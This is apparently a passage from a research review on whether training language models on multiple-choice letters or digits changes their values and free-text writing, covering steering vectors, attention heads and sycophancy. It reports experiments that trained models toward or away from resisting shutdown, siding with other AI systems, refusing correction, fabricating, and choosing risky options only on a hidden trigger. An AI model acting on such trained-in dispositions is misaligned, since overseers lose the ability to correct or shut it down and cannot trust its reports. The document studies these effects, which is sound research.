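The test outside the survey used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labeled each post with its main value and with the verdicts that people who care a lot or little about that value would reach. In one post, the writer has only recently paid off a debt and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labeled the value as security and judged that someone who cares little about it would blame the writer. Two people rated 290 of the labeled posts for reasonableness, giving the choice of value 4.10 out of 5 and the verdicts 4.38.

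The model then divided its probability among three fixed verdicts: in the wrong, not in the wrong, and neutral. Nie and colleagues calculate the gain from how each probability differs from the control's. A change in the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value counts fully, a change in the opposite verdict counts negatively, and a change in the third counts half. Suppose the expected verdict is "in the wrong", and training raises its probability from the control's 20% to 25%, lowers "not in the wrong" from 70% to 65%, and leaves neutral at 10%. The gain is 10 points, 5 from the rise and 5 from the fall, although only 5 points of probability have moved. The table shows the gains for the seven values with enough posts.

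| Value rated 1 in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| **Weighted average** | **5.1** | **10.6** | **18.5** |

If all the probability moved directly between the two opposite verdicts, the averages would correspond to shifts of about 2.5 to 9 percentage points. Security accounts for more than half of Qwen3's average. Without it, the average would be about 9.5 points, close to Llama's.

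Training in the other direction, with the target value always rated 6, had weaker effects. The average shift toward the opposite verdict was 0.6 points in Falcon3, 3.6 in Llama 3.1 and 2.1 in Qwen3. The untrained models already rated most values highly, which left less room for an increase.

### Can a rule about digits explain the verdicts?

A model could fit all the training data in this experiment by answering 1 when the statement is about achievement and otherwise answering as before. This rule also passes the test on new statements, because they endorse the same value on the same scale. The training set had no reversed scale and no statements that reject achievement, either of which would have contradicted the rule.

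The rule doesn't apply to the Reddit posts, where 1 is not a possible answer. A model that had learned only this rule should give the same verdicts there as the control, with a gain of about zero. The gains were positive for most values, so training changed something besides the model's use of one digit.

The training may not have changed the intended value. Repeatedly giving the lowest rating could make a model more negative in general, including toward people who describe their conflicts. In the loan example, a harsher model would judge the writer to be in the wrong even if it gave security the same weight as before. If most security posts have the same expected verdict, this harshness could produce a large gain. Nie and colleagues could check by calculating the gain separately for posts with an expected verdict of "in the wrong" and those with "not in the wrong".

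The clearest failure is conformity, where training lowered the ratings by 1.9 to 3.1 points, as much as for many other values, but moved the verdicts slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the conformity statements. About 75% of them contain words about restraint or rules, such as "follow" and "obey", and only 20% contain words about action, such as "choose" and "pursue".

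To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements as things a person actively does, then repeated the training. The gain rose from −3.6 to 3.6 in Falcon3, from −2.4 to 2.8 in Llama 3.1 and from −3.0 to 2.0 in Qwen3. For self-direction, benevolence and universalism, they instead replaced actions with statements that something is important. This reduced the gain in all nine cases. For universalism in Qwen3, it fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

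The rewritten statements expressed the same values and had the same target digit as the originals, so models that had learned only a rule from topic to digit would have answered both versions the same way. The results show that the models responded to more than the statements' topic. They are also evidence against a robust change in values, which shouldn't depend so heavily on whether a statement describes pursuing a goal or finding it important.

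Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit test is not open-ended. Their second test is not open-ended either. It uses MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the model tries to earn points and chooses each action by its number. Training against achievement lowered all three models' game scores, which is consistent with weaker ambition. But a habit of answering 1 could also carry over to the games, because 1 is the number of an action. Such a habit fits the Falcon3 results, where training against power reduced raw points by 24, almost as much as the 29-point reduction from training against achievement. It doesn't explain why training Qwen3 against power raised its raw points by 8. Shuffling the action numbers would help distinguish weaker ambition from a habit of answering 1.

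### Risky choices and self-descriptions

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on choices between A and B in which the right answer was always the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward instead of a smaller certain one. The trained models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example contained a self-description.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. All of the trained model's self-descriptions matched its training, even when the researchers added only a very small set of trainable parameters to a single layer. They asked the model, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They also told it that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way. Finally,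 they asked it for a rating from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

A preference for the letter A or B can't produce these answers, because neither letter is an option. The model had to connect its choices between lotteries to a word such as "risk". In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) attribute many results of this kind to fine-tuning that in effect adds one constant vector to the model's internal activity, steering it toward a general concept.

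The answers are still short and could have other causes. "Risk" comes before "safety" in the first question, so a model that tends to choose the first option would give the same answer. Asking about "safety or risk" as well would rule this out. A self-description also differs from a stance on an issue. A model could accurately report that it prefers risky lotteries and still advise a retired couple to keep their savings in bonds. Asking for a page of financial advice would show whether the preference affects what the model writes for users.

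### Asking a model to explain its rating

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained models on answers in words, then tested them first with ratings and then with answers in words. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favorite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other learned to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal.

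Terry then asked nine political questions with answers from 0 to 9. Both models' answers changed, but mostly in similar ways and without a consistent liberal or conservative direction. For example, both gave answers more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. The original model had put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained models spread theirs over several. When asked about support for gay marriage, they occasionally answered 1, while the original model almost always answered 9.

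The training data may help explain this spread, because they contain about 100 different correct answers to the same question. The loss is therefore lowest when the model divides its probability among many teams, and the model may have started to do the same with numbers. Terry suggests two other explanations: the models may have learned to express opinions where they used to deny having any, or they may have become less coherent.

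To test whether the models would defend their unusual ratings, Terry inserted such a rating as the model's own answer and asked for an explanation, 50 times per rating. After a 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes wrote that its answer "should have been a 9", and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. Other explanations were incoherent or avoided the question. A changed rating therefore did not reliably predict what the model would write next about the same subject.

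Inserting the rating makes these explanations hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.1 disowned an out-of-place word that the researcher had inserted as its answer. When Terry's model withdraws a rating of 1, it may likewise be responding to a number it would rarely have chosen. A coherent defense of the rating isn't strong evidence of a stance either, because a model can make up reasons for whatever answer is already in the conversation.

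Terry asked the original model to explain only the ratings it usually gave, and it nearly always justified them. Asking it to also explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage would show how much confusion the inserted number causes without any training. Essays written without a rating first would avoid the problem.

### Which conditions separate the positive results from the null result?

Jo trained a model on answer letters and found no visible change in its free text, but worked under very different conditions from Dierking and colleagues. The table compares the experiments. The row for Bozoukov and colleagues also covers the original risk experiment, which used other models.

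| Study | Trained answer | Balanced order or scale | Always the same side? | Parameters | Test outside the format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | letter | no shuffling described | no, divided public opinion | 1 billion | free text, read for general trends | none visible |
| Dierking and colleagues | sentence | both orders | yes | at least 8 billion (Llama 3.1) | free text, scored by a model | 4.00 to 6.09 out of 7 |
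| Nie and colleagues | digit | 1 always the lowest rating | yes, for one value | 7 to 8 billion | three fixed verdicts | average gains of 5.1 to 18.5 points |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | risky option | not reported | yes | 9 billion | one word or a number | all answers matched the training |
| Terry | team name | no options shown | one region, many teams | 32 billion | political ratings, then explanations | ratings shifted, explanations mixed |

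Dierking and colleagues may have found such a large change in free text because they trained on written targets. This training raised the probability of words that describe an action relative to words that describe its opposite, and similar words can appear in a paragraph. Training on a letter has no such direct effect. But some kinds of transfer don't require written targets, since Nie and colleagues found transfer after training only on digits.

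Nie and colleagues also tried written targets on the same statements. They used direct preference optimization to make the models favor sentences that oppose the target value over sentences that support it. The average gains on the Reddit posts were 1.1 points in Falcon3, −3.6 in Llama 3.1 and 0.3 in Qwen3, far below those from training on digits. This comparison changed the training method along with the target, so it can't isolate the effect of written targets, but it does show that they don't guarantee more transfer.

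Counterbalancing the answer order should make training more likely to change a model's stance, because it removes the easiest shortcuts. The strongest free-text result comes from a balanced design. Nie and colleagues still found some transfer with a scale that always ran in the same direction, so balance may strengthen the effect without being essential. None of these studies compared a model trained on balanced items with one trained on the same items in a fixed order.

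**One-sided labels** are the clearest difference between the other experiments and Jo's, which used divided targets. Dierking and colleagues came closest to testing this condition by itself, reversing 25% or 45% of the preferences used to train the reward model in their reinforcement learning experiments. At the strongest setting, the language model chose the majority's pole on 92% of questions with unanimous preferences, 93% with a 75/25 split and 70% with a 55/45 split.

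These percentages come from lettered answers, so they don't show how disagreement affects free text. The disagreement also reached the language model only through the reward model. With a 75/25 split, the reward model scored the majority's answer higher on most questions, which turned divided preferences back into a nearly one-sided signal. Fine-tuning directly on percentages, as Jo did, preserves the division.

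**Model size** also differs. Jo's model has 1 billion parameters, while the others have at least 7 billion. A larger model may more readily connect a letter with the position it stands for, but these studies can't show that. The three models that Nie and colleagues tested are almost the same size, yet the largest average gain is more than three times the smallest, so differences between model families could easily hide or mimic an effect of size.

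No experiment here varies these four conditions one at a time and measures free text each time. The most informative missing experiment would train a model on answer letters, with labels that always favor one side, and then score paragraphs it writes on the same issue. Dierking and colleagues' setup would need only one change to do this: label the two actions A and B in the training prompts and make the letter the target, still showing the actions in both orders. If the free-text average then stayed near 4, the written targets would account for most of the original shift. If it again rose to about 6, training on letters alone would be enough to change what a model writes, and Jo's null result would have to be due to the divided targets, the small model or the less sensitive test.

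Testing every combination of the four conditions, with two versions of each, would take 16 training setups, not counting repeats with different random seeds. The runs could be short, because most of the shift in Llama 3.1's free text appeared within the first 48 steps.

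## Do a model's internal activations carry the answer letter or the opinion?

A model's activations can carry both the answer letter and the opinion, and researchers can partly separate the two by changing which letter stands for which answer. Most studies of this kind used exam questions or traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the studies described here compared a model's activations before and after training on survey opinions.

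### How a steering vector is made

Each layer of a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, for instance from the list of options to the place where the answer will appear. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, which changes the output without changing the model's parameters.

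Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed such vectors from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with A for yes and B for no. The researchers ran the model on each question twice, once with A already filled in as the answer and once with B. They recorded the activations at that letter in one layer, then averaged the differences over hundreds of questions:

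v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, target letter) − a(question, other letter)]

Here N is the number of questions and a stands for the activations. Steering the model means multiplying v by a chosen strength and adding the result at every token after the user's prompt. A single letter can carry information about behavior because a model that seems to have just answered A usually goes on to justify that answer.

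The two runs differ only in the letter, so v can also include the difference between the letters. Suppose this difference adds L when the target is A and −L when it is B. If a share p of the targets are A, the average contains (2p − 1) × L. This is 0.4L when 70 of 100 targets are A and zero when the split is even. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always formed separate clusters for A and B, while clusters for the behavior appeared only about a third of the way through the layers.

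### Balanced letters, uneven steering

The answer letter can still matter when the target answers are split evenly between A and B. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for 40 data sets with this even split, using two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how much the target letter's lead in logits grew as they increased the strength of the vector. In several data sets, the lead shrank for almost half of the questions.

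Whether the target behavior was labeled A or B explained much of this variation in some data sets and little in others. The letter that made the models easier to steer also differed between data sets. It was B on questions about accepting a new, neutral goal and A on questions about whether the model knows it is a language model.

An invented example shows how the letter can explain so much of the variance. Suppose a vector raises the target's lead by 3 when the target is B and lowers it by 1 when the target is A. If the two letters are equally common, the average effect is 1. The letter shifts each question's effect 2 away from that average, which contributes a variance of 4. If the total variance is 5, the letter explains 80% of it. An ordinary preference for B would not affect these figures, because it is the same with and without the vector.

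Tan and colleagues don't establish why balancing fails. One possibility is that L cancels out but the behavior affects the activations differently under each letter. They measured only lettered answers, so their results don't show whether the same vectors would work more evenly on free text. Changing the type of prompt doesn't solve the problem either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven prompt types. All seven worked on average but often moved individual answers the wrong way.

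### Keeping the vector and changing the letters

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what a vector controls. They used NormBank, a data set that classifies behavior in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They computed each vector with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If a vector meant to favor "expected" still makes C more likely when C means "normal", it controls the letter rather than the judgment.

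The table shows averages over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The numbers measure how far the vector shifted the model's preference, in log-probability, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Letters in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Two categories trade letters (average of 3 versions) | 3.63 | 0.92 |
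| All three categories change letters (average of 2 versions) | 3.04 | −0.65 |

If the letter and the meaning each add a fixed amount, and the vector leaves the category it doesn't involve unchanged, then a letter effect of about 3.6 and a meaning effect of about 1.0 come close to all the numbers in the table. By this rough estimate, nearly four fifths of the original effect came from the letter.

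When the researchers replaced the labels with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, the effect also carried over from C to Z and to 3. This held even when they reordered the rows, so the vector encoded something like "the third symbol" more than a position in the list.

This is like fine-tuning on an opinion dataset in which every target is A, but with steering instead. The letter and the meaning always coincided in the data the researchers used to compute the vector, and the vector mostly represented the letter. This doesn't show that fine-tuning, or a vector computed from balanced data, would divide its effect between letter and meaning in the same way.

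The result also depends on the task. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, okay or good, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. But Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on this dataset and about three quarters of the way through the model on NormBank. The letter effect on NormBank emerged mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference.

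### Letter training that changed free text

The experiments by Jo and by Dierking and colleagues left open whether one-sided training on letters alone can change what a model writes. Panickssery and colleagues had already tested something close to this, as a comparison for their steering method. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B Chat on A/B answers that always expressed a behavior and another on answers that always expressed its opposite. Then they asked questions without answer options and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 0 to 10 for the behavior.

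| Behavior | New lettered questions right, trained toward / away | Free text, untrained | Free text, trained toward | Free text, trained away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AI systems | 84% / 88% | 0.26 | 3.66 | 0.20 |
| Accepting correction | 96% / 88% | 2.82 | 6.49 | 1.60 |
| Making things up | 100% / 70% | 3.28 | 5.12 | 3.96 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 100% / 100% | 1.65 | 3.50 | 0.92 |
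| Accepting being shut down | 90% / 64% | 4.75 | 8.86 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 44% / 90% | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Refusing requests | 100% / 100% | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.34 |

For six of the seven behaviors, the model trained toward the behavior scored higher in free text than the one trained away from it. A letter preference can't explain this gap, which ranged from 1.0 points for refusals to 8.9 for accepting shutdown.

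The model trained toward sycophancy got only 44% of the new lettered questions right, which is worse than guessing. It hadn't learned the behavior even in the trained format, so there was nothing to carry over to free text, though the paper describes sycophancy as a failure to transfer. Training against making things up slightly raised the score for making things up, from 3.28 to 3.96, so some of the changes may be side effects of training.

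Letter targets therefore don't prevent a model's free text from changing. That makes the divided targets, the small model and the less sensitive reading of the texts more likely explanations for Jo's null result. This is still only indirect evidence about political opinions, since most of the behaviors concern how a model treats requests or describes itself. For most of the behaviors, the free-text questions were lettered questions with the options removed, so their wording stayed close to the training.

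Steering vectors transfer less consistently to free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) takes vectors and settings chosen on two-option questions and applies them to open-ended ones. The table shows the average score for each behavior.

| Behavior | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

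Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in either direction. Hallucination increased whichever way the researchers steered, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over the behavior. A vector that works on lettered answers may therefore have a different effect when the model writes a paragraph, even if the vector doesn't simply encode a letter.

### How a model connects an option to its letter

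Studies of symbol binding suggest where in a model a letter preference and an opinion might differ. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) traced most of the direct push toward the right letter in Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, to 32 attention heads and 13 other components. Some of these heads, called correct letter heads, locate the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. They seem to find it partly through a signal for "the Nth item in a list", but this signal only partially explained their behavior when the labels were random letters.

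Models can need an extra step to handle unusual labels. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching, which inserts activations from one run of a model into another run. In Olmo 7B Instruct, with the usual labels, a single attention head in layer 24 largely determined the letter. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model's intermediate layers first favored A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. This late switch may be one reason models trained only on A to D can fail with unfamiliar labels.

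In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied when Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B select an option and when they attach its letter. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Right after the last option, a probe could predict the winning option's position in the list. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, a probe for the new letter failed at that point and succeeded only close to the answer. They conclude that the models first select an option by its content and then attach the letter.

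The evidence for early selection is weaker than the evidence for late selection. Patching the probed signal right after the last option hardly affected the answer, but patching it at the final token before the answer had a clear effect. The early signal may accompany the decision without causing it.

A model also can't always choose an answer while it processes the options, because the question may come after them. In the Llama 3 models tested in *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, nearly the same attention heads contributed to the right letter whether the question came before or after the options. This is evidence against the idea that models mainly work by marking each option as right or wrong when they reach it.

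The two-stage account suggests that, in opinion training, a letter shortcut would need to change only the late step that produces the letter, while a stance would have to change the earlier step that selects an option. None of these researchers tested this, and their questions all had right answers that the models could already find. Even a change in the earlier step could reflect a stance that the model takes only in the format it was trained on.

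### Attention heads that work without letters

Components that researchers find with lettered questions can also matter without them. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied cases where a model abandons a right answer because the user states a wrong one. Each question came in three versions:

| Version | User's stated opinion | Right answer | Model's answer |
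|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | D | D |
| Opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | D | B |
| Letters swapped | none | B | B |

The output changes from D to B in both altered versions, but only one contains an opinion. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output in the plain version and measured how far the model returned to D. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads from layer 17 onward had similar effects in both altered versions, so these heads probably retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. Some earlier heads had a strong effect only when the user had stated an opinion. Disabling a few of these opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on the plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads shared this role.

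To check whether the opinion heads only track letters, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before, and the effects of all early heads correlated at 0.85 between the two settings. The results were almost identical when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen.

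These heads carry an opinion that the user states in the prompt about a factual question. Opinion training is different because a model fine-tuned to favor the death penalty has to express that view when the prompt doesn't state it. The TriviaQA test also measured only the first token of a short answer, so it doesn't show what the heads do when the model writes a paragraph.

Influences on an answer may not all act through the same heads. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of the top ten heads were the same, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Some of the heads involved seem to suppress the model's first answer instead of promoting a particular new one.

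### When one vector does the work of fine-tuning

In some cases, fine-tuning acts much like a steering vector. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices, and training only layer 22 worked as well as training every layer. They calculated what the trained parameters added to the activations in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along almost the same line throughout both texts.

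They also trained a single vector from scratch and added it only at the last token before the answer. The model then identified itself as risky or safe at least as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Words linked to the vectors from the safe version included "cautious" and "lowering", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

Training on a narrow set of choices can have wider effects if the model already has a direction for risk in its activations that many of its other abilities use. Pushing the activations along that direction changes all of those abilities. If the model has a similar direction for political outlook, training on a few lettered questions might change its essays too.

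But a constant vector can also be a shortcut, since it may raise the logit for A on every question. Researchers who find that fine-tuning added one vector therefore can't tell what the model learned until they test the vector with the letters swapped and with no letters at all.

One of the tasks shows that a vector can work in the training format and fail outside it. Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A single vector achieved nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. But when they asked the model about the trigger, it did worse than before training. Ordinary fine-tuning failed in the same way, so the limitation isn't specific to vectors.

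### Comparing activations before and after opinion training

Researchers could test this directly by combining these methods. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on lettered questions where "favor the death penalty" is always A, and another on questions where it is A half the time. They would then give the trained and untrained models the same new questions, each with both letter assignments. For each trained model, they would subtract the untrained model's activations just before the answer and average the differences over the two assignments to get a vector for what training changed.

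Adding this vector to the untrained model would test what it carries:

| What the vector carries | "Favor" is A | "Favor" is B | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for A | more in favor | more opposed | unchanged |
| Stance that works only with options | more in favor | more in favor | unchanged |
| General stance | more in favor | more in favor | more in favor |

A mixed vector would fall between the rows, as most of the NormBank vectors did. Subtracting the vector from the trained model is the reverse check. If the vector caused the trained model's essays to shift, removing it should move them back.

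Adding a vector while the model writes an essay could also produce an effect that training never had. In a model with a format-bound stance, the activations may shift only after a list of options, but adding the same shift while the model writes an essay might still influence the essay. Researchers should therefore first check whether the trained model's activations shift in the same direction when it writes essays without the added vector, much as Wang and colleagues did with the Trafalgar passage. Mazeika and colleagues' utility control method would be a useful case because it penalizes changes in activations on ordinary text during training.

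If the essays don't change, the researchers may have added the vector at the wrong layer or with too little strength. They can test for this with a second vector, computed from essays for and against the death penalty, which should change new essays if the method works at all. Random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the answers. Trying several layers also makes sense, because the letter effect on NormBank was strongest late in the model, while Panickssery and colleagues got their best results with Llama 2 7B at layer 13, well before the end.
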